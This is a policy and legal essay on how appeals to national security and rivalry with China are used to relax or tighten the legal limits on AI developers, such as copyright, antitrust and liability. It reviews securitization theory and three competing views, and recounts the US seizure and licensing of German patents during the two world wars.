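# National security claims and the legal limits on AI developers

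## What legal limits AI developers face and how a government can suspend them

Governments have often set aside ordinary commercial law in the name of national defence. During the two world wars, the United States seized patents, pressed rival manufacturers to share theirs, postponed antitrust cases and ordered inventors to keep their inventions secret. Companies and officials now make similar arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), citing competition with China as a reason to relax the rules on firms that build AI systems, and sometimes to tighten them. Most of the historical evidence on how such arguments affect the law is American, so it supports conclusions about the United States better than about other countries.

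A legal limit is a rule that someone can enforce against a company. A suspension is any act that stops the rule from applying or stops people from enforcing it. It can be a statute, an executive order, an agreement, or a prosecutor's decision not to bring a case.

### The limits

AI developers have fought over copyright in court more than any other legal limit. To train a model, a developer copies very large amounts of text, images or music, and copyright forbids copying without the owner's permission. American developers defend this copying as fair use, a doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying, depending largely on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Judges have to apply the doctrine case by case, as the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, stressed in a brief against OpenAI.

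US courts have so far ruled differently on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises two Californian rulings. In the first, the judge held that Anthropic's training of a language model was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not, and the company then settled. In the second, the judge thought that such training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because lawyers for the authors suing it had argued their case badly. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on summaries written by the editors of Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes this as the first ruling by a US appeals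 court on AI training. Unlike a chatbot, Ross's product did not generate new text.

Ross had presented that dispute as one about the future of legal technology, but the court called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross's argument was about innovation rather than security, but the tactic is much the same. A litigant asks the judge to consider a large question in place of a small one, and the judge can decline.

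A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the application. This limits an AI developer that wants to use a technique or chip design someone else has patented. Antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices or dividing up markets, and forbids a dominant firm from protecting its monopoly by shutting out rivals. It also allows the government to challenge mergers that would reduce competition. Even an agreement among AI companies to slow down for safety could raise an antitrust question.

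In the United States, liability for harm comes mostly from state law. Anyone injured by a careless act or a defective product can sue whoever was responsible. In 2025, for example, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. These rules apply to every industry, but a few newer laws apply only to AI. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union has its AI Act. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes the European law as a chain of certification, in which the maker of a high-risk system must show that it meets the rules before it can reach the market.

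### What a court can order

How effective a legal rule is depends on the remedy for breaking it. Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay for harm already done. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Judges mostly use injunctions where money would not be enough, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. A company that disobeys an injunction faces punishment for contempt of court, according to FindLaw.

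The difference between an injunction and damages matters a good deal in bargaining. Suppose a manufacturer's engine infringes a patent on one small valve. If the patent's owner can get an injunction, the owner can stop production, so the manufacturer may pay far more than the valve is worth to continue. If the owner can get only damages, the manufacturer keeps producing the engine and a court sets the price later.

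Winning a patent case does not automatically bring an injunction either. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, US judges in patent cases have had to ask, among other things, whether an injunction would serve the public interest. A judge can consider national defence as part of that question without the government using any emergency power. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups concerned about whales had won an injunction that restricted the navy's use of sonar in training off California. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the navy had challenged, because it thought the public interest in realistic training clearly outweighed the harm the groups feared.

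Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. LSU Law Center's *Current Status of Federal Sovereign Immunity* gives the modern, practical case for the doctrine, which is that it protects the public treasury and keeps the threat of private lawsuits from influencing officials' decisions. Congress has consented to many kinds of suit, but it sets the terms and often allows only claims for money. An injured party who has to sue the government instead of a company may therefore be able to seek money but not an injunction.

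Many government lawsuits end before a verdict in a consent decree, a court order that settles the case on terms the defendant accepts. The defendant usually admits no wrongdoing but must follow the terms as it would any other court order. A consent decree led to the breakup of the telephone company AT&T in 1984.

### Six ways to suspend a limit

A government that wants to free a company, or itself, from one of these rules has several tools.

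1. Taking the right away. Around the end of the First World War the US government seized German-owned chemical patents and sold them to a new American company, the Chemical Foundation.
2. Replacing an injunction with money from the state. Under Section 1498, a US statute, the owner of a patent or copyright that a contractor uses for the government cannot stop the work and can only sue the United States for compensation.
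3. Granting immunity. In 2008 Congress shielded telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001.
4. Deferring enforcement. In 1942 the US Justice Department agreed to postpone antitrust cases that would get in the way of war production.
5. Exempting an activity from a statute. The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.
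6. Displacing one law by another. Federal law reserves the radiation safety of American nuclear plants to a federal regulator, so a state cannot add stricter rules of its own. Lawyers call this preemption when federal law displaces state law.

These methods overlap in practice, and one statute can use several at once. They are still worth distinguishing because different people bear the loss. When a state seizes a right without paying, the owner bears the whole loss. When it substitutes money for an injunction, taxpayers pay and the owner loses the power to refuse. When it grants immunity, the injured party bears the loss.

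An exemption from a statute makes the conduct lawful, at least under that statute, while immunity can leave the conduct unlawful but block lawsuits by the people it harmed. Preemption is harder to judge in the abstract because the federal rule that replaces a state rule may be stricter or weaker, and Congress can also forbid states to act without setting a rule of its own.

Deferring enforcement is the easiest way for a government to suspend a legal limit. Prosecutors always choose which cases to bring, so no legislature has to vote and there may be little for anyone to challenge. But deferral does not fully protect a developer, at least in antitrust, because a competitor or customer can sue even if the government will not.

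A government can suspend these limits without declaring a general state of emergency. One of the Gifford Lectures, a long-running Scottish lecture series, describes "piecemeal" emergency legislation that suspends portions of the law while the rest stays in force. The lecturer had in mind the treatment of terrorist suspects after September 2001, but the description fits commercial law well. Some of the post-2001 measures had sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, while others were permanent.

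Secrecy leaves a rule in place but hides the facts a person would need to enforce it, and its effect can be as complete as suspending the rule. In 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia and killed several civilian engineers. Three of their widows sued the government for negligence, as a statute allowed them to do. The air force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The widows could not get the document most likely to prove their case, and they settled. A secrecy order on an invention goes further, since the government also withholds the patent for as long as the order lasts.

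### How a security claim does its work

National security framing means presenting a legal or commercial question as a matter of national defence or rivalry with a foreign power, so that ordinary limits seem not to apply. The best-known account of how this happens is securitization theory, from the field of international relations. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

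Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lays out the parts of the three scholars' account. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something of value, such as a state, an industry or a way of life, faces a threat to its existence. If an audience accepts the claim, exceptional measures that it would otherwise have refused become legitimate. In the scholars' words, this "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". A declaration that the audience has not accepted is only an attempt, which they call a securitizing move.

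The theory treats the declaration as an act, not just a description. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, an essay that preceded the book, Wæver compared it to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. A state that calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver argued that the people who hold power also decide what counts as a threat, and that others cannot easily prevent them from using the label for their own ends.

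The audience is harder to identify. Buzan and Wæver's later definition, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, refers to an understanding within a "political community", but it is hard to say when a whole community has accepted something. The audience is easier to identify in legal disputes because a company cannot suspend a law by itself. It has to persuade someone who can, such as a legislature, a president, a prosecutor or a judge.

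Opponents of breaking up large technology companies have argued that doing so would harm national security. In 2018 a photographer caught Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a reply in case anyone proposed to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, traced the argument from there. In 2021 an industry lobby group published a paper arguing that a set of antitrust bills endangered national security, and twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter. *Politico* later found that all twelve had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to. President Biden had by then rejected the argument in his executive order on competition, which held that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. The bills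 never became law, but this does not show that the argument persuaded Congress, because bills fail for many reasons.

The theory is weak here because it counts a securitization as successful only when extraordinary measures follow, while much security policy is made through ordinary procedures, as the political scientist Rita Floyd has pointed out. The sonar case is an example, and so is any exemption that a legislature passes by a normal majority. Floyd's remedy is to look at conduct. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd separates "merely" rhetorical securitizations, where someone names a threat and the audience accepts it, from full ones, where someone with power then behaves differently. The equivalent test for a legal limit is whether people could still enforce the rule after the claim was made.

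National security claims can also be used to argue for more rules. Speakers who name AI itself as the danger are asking for new limits on developers, while those who name defeat by China are usually asking for relief from existing ones. Guo and Zhang found that American and Chinese official texts from 2023 to 2025 used the vocabulary of AI safety differently. In the American documents, "safety" appeared near the engineering terms "robustness" and "reliability", while the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, appeared near "stability". Counts of neighbouring words cannot show what any government went on to do, but they give reason not to assume that talk of security always has the same legal result.

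A claim can count as securitization even if the threat is real and the speaker believes every word. For example, a country at war may need aircraft at once while two manufacturers are deadlocked over patents. If the government overrides the patents, the owners lose the injunction as a remedy, whether the shortage is real or invented. The truth of the claim matters for judging whether the suspension was justified.

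Floyd's *Symposium introduction* adapts conditions from the ethics of war to judge when exceptional measures are justified. They include an objective threat to existence, a sincere aim of meeting that threat, more expected good than harm, and better prospects than less harmful alternatives offer. Floyd allows that perhaps no real case satisfies them all. A government that meets the conditions may still choose not to act, but once the threat has gone, it has a duty to withdraw the measures immediately, and ideally to announce that it has done so.

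## Three views of what security claims do to those limits

Floyd's conditions apply to one suspension at a time. Writers on AI policy argue more often about what usually happens to a legal limit after someone invokes national security. Some hold that the claim frees companies from the law, and that they stay free after the threat has passed (the escape view). Others hold that a country can lose a decisive technology by imposing limits that its rivals do not bear, so loosening those limits is a legitimate choice (the handicap view). Still others hold that security claims mostly bind companies to the state, so people should fear unchecked government power more than unchecked firms (the control view).

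### The escape view

The escape view starts from the premise that weaker rules save a company money whether or not it has a foreign rival, so the company would want them anyway and the rival only gives it a better argument. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta both cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025, to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was well known. The AI Now Institute had earlier found the same argument in debates about privacy. Zuckerberg warned in 2018 that requiring consent for facial recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors", and in 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill on similar grounds. Such claims imply that China had no data protection law, although it was developing such law at the time.

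Normally a legislature can weigh a safety rule's burdens against the harm it prevents and reach a compromise. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that security framing rules out compromise by turning a question with several reasonable answers into one of national survival, so that lenient regulation becomes "the only patriotic option".

Finally, the escape view needs a reason why the freedom would last. The AI Now Institute offers one in its account of how the "AI race" became a permanent cause with its own organisations. Congress had set up a National Security Commission on AI, which closed in October 2021. That same month its leaders, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former official Ylli Bajraktari, started a privately funded successor with the same stated goals. The new group modelled itself on a Cold War study project of 1956 and described technology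 platforms as "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore". Once officials regard a company as a national asset, they see any rule that costs it money as harmful to the nation, even after a particular alarm has faded.

On this view, companies escape the law and nobody with power has much reason to restore it. The AI debate itself offers little evidence for the second claim. Both works concentrate on what companies asked for, and only older cases can show whether suspended limits were restored.

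Abiri also argues that the bargain fails as security policy. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". The bargain makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

To assess whether leads last, the article uses a public ranking in which people vote on competing models' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Knowledge spreads through published models, researchers who change jobs and cheaper training methods. If a lead lasts only months, the time to tidy up may never come, because there is always another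 lead to win.

The evidence on whether rules slow developers is more mixed than Abiri acknowledges. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators examined it. This shows that Chinese developers do face rules, contrary to what some believe, and that rules can cause delay. Outside AI, the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let the agency charge fees and reformed its procedures. A well-funded regulator can evidently work faster than a poorly funded one, though ten months is a long time in AI. The article concedes that bad rules do real damage, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

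Abiri tests the claim about security over three time horizons, taken from the 2023 Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Over about a year, the main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. The proposed defences include labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms rank posts, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Over one to three years, AI could help many more people make biological weapons, and the defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models before release. Beyond three years, developers might build systems that match or exceed human abilities, and nobody may be able to recall such a system if it pursues the wrong goal. In each period, deregulation would remove the tools a government needs to counter the threat it has named.

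This is a strong argument against dropping safety rules, but it has little bearing on copyright or antitrust. A government could excuse developers from paying authors and still require them to test whether their models could help someone build bioweapons. The article also argues against an extreme version of the opposing case, in which every extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. A defender of looser rules needs to claim only that a particular rule does more harm than good.

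### The handicap view

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI plan should include. The government published 10,068 replies, according to NITRD, the federal programme that helped collect them. Abiri reads the largest developers' replies as proof that the industry had adopted the language of national security, but their requests were not identical. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, the most capable ones. Anthropic, which also wrote of maintaining American dominance, wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful system quickly.

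The reply from OpenAI (2025) contains nearly all of the handicap view. The company started from the premise that AI is unlike an ordinary industry. It said it was approaching artificial general intelligence, broadly a system with human-level abilities across most kinds of work, and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It argued that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

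The claim that legal limits burden American developers more than Chinese ones makes this an argument about law. American states can enforce their AI laws more easily against an American company than against a Chinese one. According to OpenAI, Chinese developers will also train on copyrighted work whatever American courts decide, and probably already have the same data. Strict copyright would therefore slow American companies while giving authors little protection. If Chinese developers have free access to data and American ones lose fair use, the company wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

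On this view, the country should therefore ease the legal limits on its own developers. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year and proposed a voluntary partnership with the Department of Commerce instead. Companies that joined would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged that preemption would require an act of Congress. It also asked the government to follow the copyright lawsuits and weigh in where officials saw important principles at risk.

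Some of the letter's requests would have burdened other people. OpenAI suggested a national security waiver from environmental review for energy projects that serve AI. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize some orders over others, so that data centres could get turbines and transformers sooner. Other buyers of that equipment would presumably have had to wait longer.

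*In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025) makes a more detailed argument about copyright. Hwang is general counsel of the publishing platform Substack, and Levine works on technology competition at a think tank. They counted more than forty lawsuits against American AI developers. A US court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was intentional. For a million works, the total would be between $750 million and $150 billion, which they argue many developers could not survive.

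Hwang and Levine argue that paying for licences would not solve the problem, because someone would have to work out how much each text contributed to a model, persuade very different creators to accept one price, and set up a central body to collect the money. They add that developers could leave for Japan, Singapore or Israel, which have changed their copyright laws to allow training. They want Congress, or preferably the courts, to declare that training on publicly available data is lawful.

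Hwang and Levine prefer to rely on the courts, and much of their article argues that training already counts as fair use, by analogy with cases such as the one in which a court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine. If that reading of the law is correct, a court could rule for the developers without suspending any legal limit. The security argument about China is needed only if training would otherwise infringe copyright. In that case, authors would lose a right they now hold, and the proposed remedy would not pay them for it.

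DeepSeek acknowledged using Anna's Archive, an online library that includes pirated books, to train one of its models. Hwang and Levine think this technically broke Chinese rules and infer that Beijing cares more about censoring a model's answers than about copyright. But much of the Chinese advantage they describe comes from public spending. Chinese authorities have opened government data to developers, created exchanges for trading datasets and planned training for people who label data. The United States could do the same without limiting anyone's copyright, and Hwang and Levine complain that most American government data is on paper in boxes. Under Floyd's conditions, that milder alternative counts against an exemption.

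Anthropic, one of the defendants the article singled out, has not been ruined as predicted. It settled and went on developing models. This is weak evidence for or against the prediction, because the company had won on the training itself.

Supporters of the escape and handicap views draw opposite conclusions from the same narrow lead. OpenAI argues that even a modest legal burden could be decisive when the lead is so small. Abiri argues that a lead rivals can erase in months is not worth any permanent loss of safety. The disagreement depends on what a country could do with a few months' advantage. Abiri accepts that the loss might be rational if a year of superiority let a government secure its infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence.

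### Looser law at home and tighter controls on exports

People who want to free AI developers from domestic rules often appear alongside people who want to keep American technology out of China. Both groups talk about winning a race, but the first wants fewer legal limits and the second wants more, since export controls forbid sales that companies would otherwise make.

In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told a Senate committee that light regulation at home is compatible with export controls. Light regulation has never meant selling sensitive technology to hostile powers, Feith argued: "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union." Feith supported a package of new restrictions, including one on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies over the internet. OpenAI similarly wanted relief from state laws while keeping strict export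 controls on countries aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

Companies that sell chips have different interests from companies that buy them. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, personally lobbied President Trump to let the company resume selling its H20 chip in China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts Huang's argument that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. Trump agreed, and former security officials called his decision "a strategic misstep". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended it by saying that Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials responded by telling developers not to buy the chip. Supporters and opponents of the limit on sales both appealed to national security.

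The evidence on whether the controls work depends on whether one measures chips or models. Feith reports that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as those of its Chinese competitor Huawei, and that Huawei would probably make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Abiri writes that the gap between American and Chinese models had nearly closed by early 2025, and notes that DeepSeek had trained a strong model on chips that American rules restricted. Both can be right, because a country can be well behind in hardware and still get good results from it, especially if smugglers help. Feith cites one estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

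The success of export controls would, if anything, weaken the case for loosening domestic rules. The further behind a rival is in computing power, the more time a country has to test its models and pay its authors.

### The control view

The clearest recent statements of the control view come from critics of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In early 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

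These critics begin with an imbalance of power. A company can refuse a contract, but a government can also punish the refusal, using laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Quartz (2026) reported that the two statutes behind the designation were meant to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* described applying the designation to an American company in apparent retaliation for a failed negotiation as "without precedent". Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management, told Northeastern University (2026) that the government might be using its authority over supply chains as leverage in negotiations with American businesses.

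They also argue that punishing one company disciplines the rest. Council on Foreign Relations analysis at the time noted that private companies as well as government agencies had begun to move away from Anthropic's tools. MacCleery (2026), a legal advocate, warned that draft federal guidelines would make every government AI supplier give up the limits Anthropic had tried to keep. On that account, the state can get companies to comply without a law requiring it, by making refusal too expensive.

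The last premise is that AI makes government power more dangerous than before. Feith, who supports a strong security policy, explains that governments can now combine voice recordings, biometric scans, locations, purchases and medical records to track or coerce particular people, with a reach that twentieth-century tyrants lacked. Feith was thinking mainly of Beijing, but the technology is available to any state. If a developer's refusal is one of the few obstacles to such uses, the most important limits are those that protect its right to refuse.

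Relief from the law can also increase the state's hold over a company. The partnership that OpenAI proposed would protect participating companies from liability. A company that depends on such protection has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant it. So does a company whose antitrust case has been deferred, because a prosecutor can revive the case. In a comparable example from ordinary law enforcement, Chinese regulators moved against the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and some analysts cited by the AI Now Institute thought that the state was using the threat of competition law to make companies follow its industrial policy.

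Some who distrust the Pentagon also doubt that Anthropic is a safeguard. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* describes Anthropic's stand as mostly posturing by a company that had accepted a $200 million defence partnership the year before. The essay adds that the Pentagon already had dozens of models whose parameters anyone can download. If so, one developer's refusal does little to prevent surveillance, and the public needs laws that bind the government directly. But the availability of substitutes also makes the punishment harder to explain by military need, which supports the suspicion that it was meant to secure compliance.

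All three views treat the company and the regulator as separate parties. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that this separation is out of date in both the United States and China, where technology companies have become a third regulatory force beside central and local government. Companies influence regulators by exploiting differences between jurisdictions, and some American states treat corporate policies and industry standards as part of the law on AI design and liability. Wu also describes companies in the AI hardware trade as both "targets and enforcers" of national security strategy. For example, one of the bills that Feith supports would require chipmakers to build in technical measures that detect when a chip has gone to a forbidden country, so the companies that lose sales because of the restriction would also enforce it.

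Wu's account raises a different problem for each view. A company that helps to write the rules has less need to escape them. China's local governments have some discretion in applying national policy, which makes the legal burdens on Chinese and American companies harder to compare than the handicap view implies. A state that relies on companies to carry out its security policy gives them bargaining power, so it is less likely to simply control them. However, the term "regulatory force" covers very different conduct. Lobbying for a weak law and checking a customer's address under a strict one both shape regulation, but only the lobbying reduces a company's obligations.

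### Four questions that divide them

The three views differ on who gains and who loses from a suspension. The escape view implies that favoured companies gain, while their competitors, customers and anyone they injure lose. Supporters of the handicap view expect the whole country to benefit, and regard the loss to a patent owner or an author as necessary for that benefit. On the control view, the state gains most, and even a company that profits at first may later lose some of its independence. These expectations can be checked by tracking who gains and loses money and legal rights after a suspension.

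The views also differ on whether suspensions achieve what their advocates promise. The handicap view depends on this most, because it justifies a legal loss by a gain in production or invention. A rise in output after a suspension would not prove that the suspension caused it, because wartime governments also spend enormous sums, build factories and guarantee purchases, any of which could raise output without a change in the law. A better test would compare the output with what the same money would have bought under the old rules, or under a milder change such as a compulsory licence with a fee. Even a real gain would not refute the escape view, because a suspension can help to win a war and still leave a company with privileges it should have lost afterwards.

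A third dispute is over whether suspended limits come back into force when the danger ends. If they regularly did, the escape view would lose its most worrying claim, and a temporary exemption for AI developers would look much safer. Compensation is a separate matter, since an inventor might be paid for the wartime use of a patent and never recover the power to refuse that use. The control view adds a further test, whether the government gave up its own emergency powers when companies returned to ordinary law, because it could restore the companies' obligations and still keep control over them.

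Finally, it is unclear whether a rivalry with no declared end resembles a war closely enough for wartime precedents to apply. The world wars ended with armistices and surrenders, which gave legislators and judges a date from which to argue that an exception had expired. Competition with China has no comparable endpoint. OpenAI's letter gives 2030 as the date by which China hopes to lead, but neither country has said the contest would stop then. Feith asks Congress for a "durable strategy", which is reasonable for export controls that may have to last for decades, but a domestic exemption that lasted as long would be hard to distinguish from a permanent change in the law. Floyd's duty to withdraw exceptional measures begins when the threat has gone, and the people who benefit from those measures can always say the threat remains.

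## Seized patents and the shield for government contractors

The seizure of German-owned patents and the rule in Section 1498 that shields government contractors from patent suits both date from the First World War. Many of the foreign owners never recovered their patents. Section 1498, which is still law, entitles patent owners to compensation, but from public funds rather than from the contractor.

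### From licences to seizure

Before the First World War, the United States imported most of its dyes and many of its medicines from Germany, or made them under German-owned patents. A naval blockade hindered these imports, and they stopped when the United States entered the war in April 1917. American manufacturers built new plants to fill the gap, but anyone who used a German-owned patent without permission risked a lawsuit. The Supreme Court noted in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926) that this industry was closely related to the production of explosives and gas.

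Congress began with a fairly mild remedy. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917, an American company could apply to the government for a compulsory licence, which let it use a German-owned patent without the owner's consent. The company paid royalties into the Treasury, which held the money in trust for the owner. The application fee could not exceed $100, according to the act's text on govinfo, the federal document archive. The owner could not sue for infringement, but could ask a court after the war to set a reasonable royalty.

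Few companies applied. The Federal Trade Commission, which ran the scheme, granted 76 licences covering 206 patents. *Enemy Patents*, an article Sargeant and Creamer wrote near the end of the Second World War, says companies held back because they did not know what rights they would have after the First World War and expected to end up in court. Both authors worked for the office that was then seizing enemy patents, so they had a reason to prefer seizure. But their complaint about litigation was fair, since 131 suits over royalties were pending less than a year after the First World War officially ended.

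The 1917 act also let the president appoint an Alien Property Custodian to take charge of enemy property in the United States. At first the Custodian was a caretaker who could sell property only to prevent waste. In March 1918 Congress let the Custodian dispose of enemy property as freely as an absolute owner. On 4 November 1918 Congress added the power to seize patents.

The armistice came a week later. The Custodian went on to seize about 12,300 patents, nearly all of them too late to help war production. The Supreme Court described the act as "strictly a war measure" in *Stoehr v. Wallace* (1921), but Congress did not declare the war over until July 1921, so the war legally lasted much longer than the fighting.

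### The Chemical Foundation

A. Mitchell Palmer, the first Custodian, wanted to free the American chemical industry from German control permanently. Palmer's staff met representatives of the manufacturers, who helped list the patents the government should take. In February 1919 they set up the Chemical Foundation, a Delaware company that would buy the patents and license them to others. The United States would get licences free. American citizens and American-controlled companies would get licences on the same terms as each other, although the board could refuse or revoke a licence.

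The Trading with the Enemy Act normally required seized property to be sold at public auction to the highest bidder. The president could waive the auction if he stated public-interest reasons, and Woodrow Wilson had delegated that power to Frank Polk, a senior State Department official. Polk authorised a private sale without advertisement. He explained in his orders that an auction might put the patents in the hands of speculators or of buyers who could not use them, whereas the foundation would license them widely.

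The foundation paid $271,850 in all. Sargeant and Creamer put the number of patents at about 5,100, or roughly $53 each, though other counts are as low as 4,500. In the same months, the Custodian sold the American subsidiary of the German company Bayer, with some 1,200 patents, for more than $5 million (Galvez-Behar 2018, *Controlling IP at War*). That buyer also got a working business, so the two prices are not directly comparable, but the difference is very large.

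By the time of the sale Palmer had become attorney general, and Francis Garvan had succeeded him as Custodian. Acting for the government, Garvan signed the patents over to the foundation, of which he was also president. Chemical manufacturers had bought the foundation's shares but could not vote them. Five trustees chosen at Palmer's direction held all the votes for 17 years, long enough for every patent to expire. The charter limited dividends to 6% a year, required the president and vice president to work without pay, and committed surplus profits to chemical research.

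In 1922 the next administration, under President Harding, sued the foundation to undo the sale. The Third Circuit's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925) summarises the complaint, which alleged that dye and chemical companies had conspired to obtain the patents and monopolise the industry. The government claimed that the manufacturers had built up a monopoly while the war kept German goods out, and wanted the patents to preserve it afterwards. Time's *National Affairs Public Interest* reported that the government considered the price, about $50 a patent, ridiculous.

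The government lost at every level. The trial court and the appeals court found no conspiracy and no deception, and the Supreme Court accepted their findings. It then went on to say how little ordinary law applied to the sale:

- It assumed that the price was far below the patents' value, and that it would have been too low to satisfy the Constitution if the owners had not been enemies. But "there is no constitutional prohibition against confiscation of enemy properties," the justices wrote, so the former owners could not complain about the price.
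- A criminal statute barred the officers of a company from acting for the government in its dealings with that company. The Court held that this law did not reach Garvan's two roles, because Congress had passed it in peacetime and the wartime act dealt with enemy property completely.
- The Court refused to examine whether Polk's reasons for a private sale were good ones, or whether the facts behind them were true.

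The war measure therefore suspended the Germans' patent rights and also removed the auction and the rule on conflicts of interest, which protected the American public against its own officials. The Court answered the concern about conflicts of interest by noting that none of the officials had a financial stake in the foundation, and that the manufacturers who did had no control over it.

American chemical companies benefited most. They gained access to German inventions, and their former competitors could no longer use those patents to shut them out. This partly fits the escape view, since the industry helped to design the measure and kept the benefit in peacetime. But equal licensing stopped the companies behind the foundation from keeping the patents for themselves, and the cap on dividends limited what they could earn from owning it. Officials also kept more control over the arrangement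 than one would expect under the escape view.

### What the German owners recovered

The peace treaties barred German owners from suing the United States over the seizures and left them to seek compensation from Germany. In the Settlement of War Claims Act of 1928, Congress released 80% of the German property the Custodian still held and temporarily withheld the rest. The act also provided compensation for some patents that the American government itself had acquired. A related provision, still in the U.S. Code, required the Custodian to refund whatever the United States had paid for such patents.

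Patents were harder to give back than money or buildings because they expire. Sargeant and Creamer estimate that fewer than 3,000 valid patents returned to their former enemy owners. Some of the others had expired before Congress arranged for their return. About 1,120 belonged to seized companies that the Custodian had sold to American buyers, and the Chemical Foundation kept the ones it had bought.

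The chemical company du Pont had taken one of the early wartime licences, covering three German patents, and had paid $61,884.98 in royalties into the Treasury. After the war, the patents' former owners, three German companies, claimed the royalties from the period before the foundation bought the patents. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Bruning v. Chemical Foundation* (1931). It held that the Custodian's later seizure had also taken their right to that money, even though the Treasury had held it in trust for them under the 1917 scheme.

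The German companies also relied on the 1928 act, which they read as allowing them to claim as though they still owned the patents. The Court answered that this reading would raise a grave constitutional objection, because it would take property from the Chemical Foundation without due process. The Constitution protected the Foundation as the American buyer of the confiscated patents, even though it had not protected the Germans from the confiscation. After a government sells a suspended right, it can restore that right to the original owner only by taking it from the buyer.

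### The second seizure

In the Second World War the government seized patents earlier and did not sell them. In April 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Custodian would take all patents under enemy control and that the government intended to keep them permanently. By late 1944 the Custodian held about 46,000 patents, patent applications and unpatented inventions. Sargeant and Creamer calculated that this was about 5% of all unexpired American patents, more than anyone else in the country owned.

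The Custodian licensed enemy patents to anyone who applied, royalty-free for the life of the patent. The administrative fee was eventually $15 a patent. The licences were non-exclusive, so several companies could use the same invention. Sargeant and Creamer explain that exclusive licences would have required officials to decide which company deserved each patent. They also thought that companies would mostly pass royalties on to the government and consumers through prices. By November 1944 the office had issued about 1,100 licences covering 8,181 patents. Economists have since used the wartime licensing of German patents to study how compulsory licences affect invention.

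American companies with existing rights generally kept them. According to Galvez-Behar, an American company with an exclusive licence from a German owner could keep it and pay its royalties to the Custodian, who could license others if war production required it. Companies that the government had seized whole also continued to manage their own patents. One of them, General Aniline and Film, had more than 3,900 patents, which officials considered more important than the other 40,000. The policy of free access for everyone therefore did not cover what may have been the most valuable patents in the collection.

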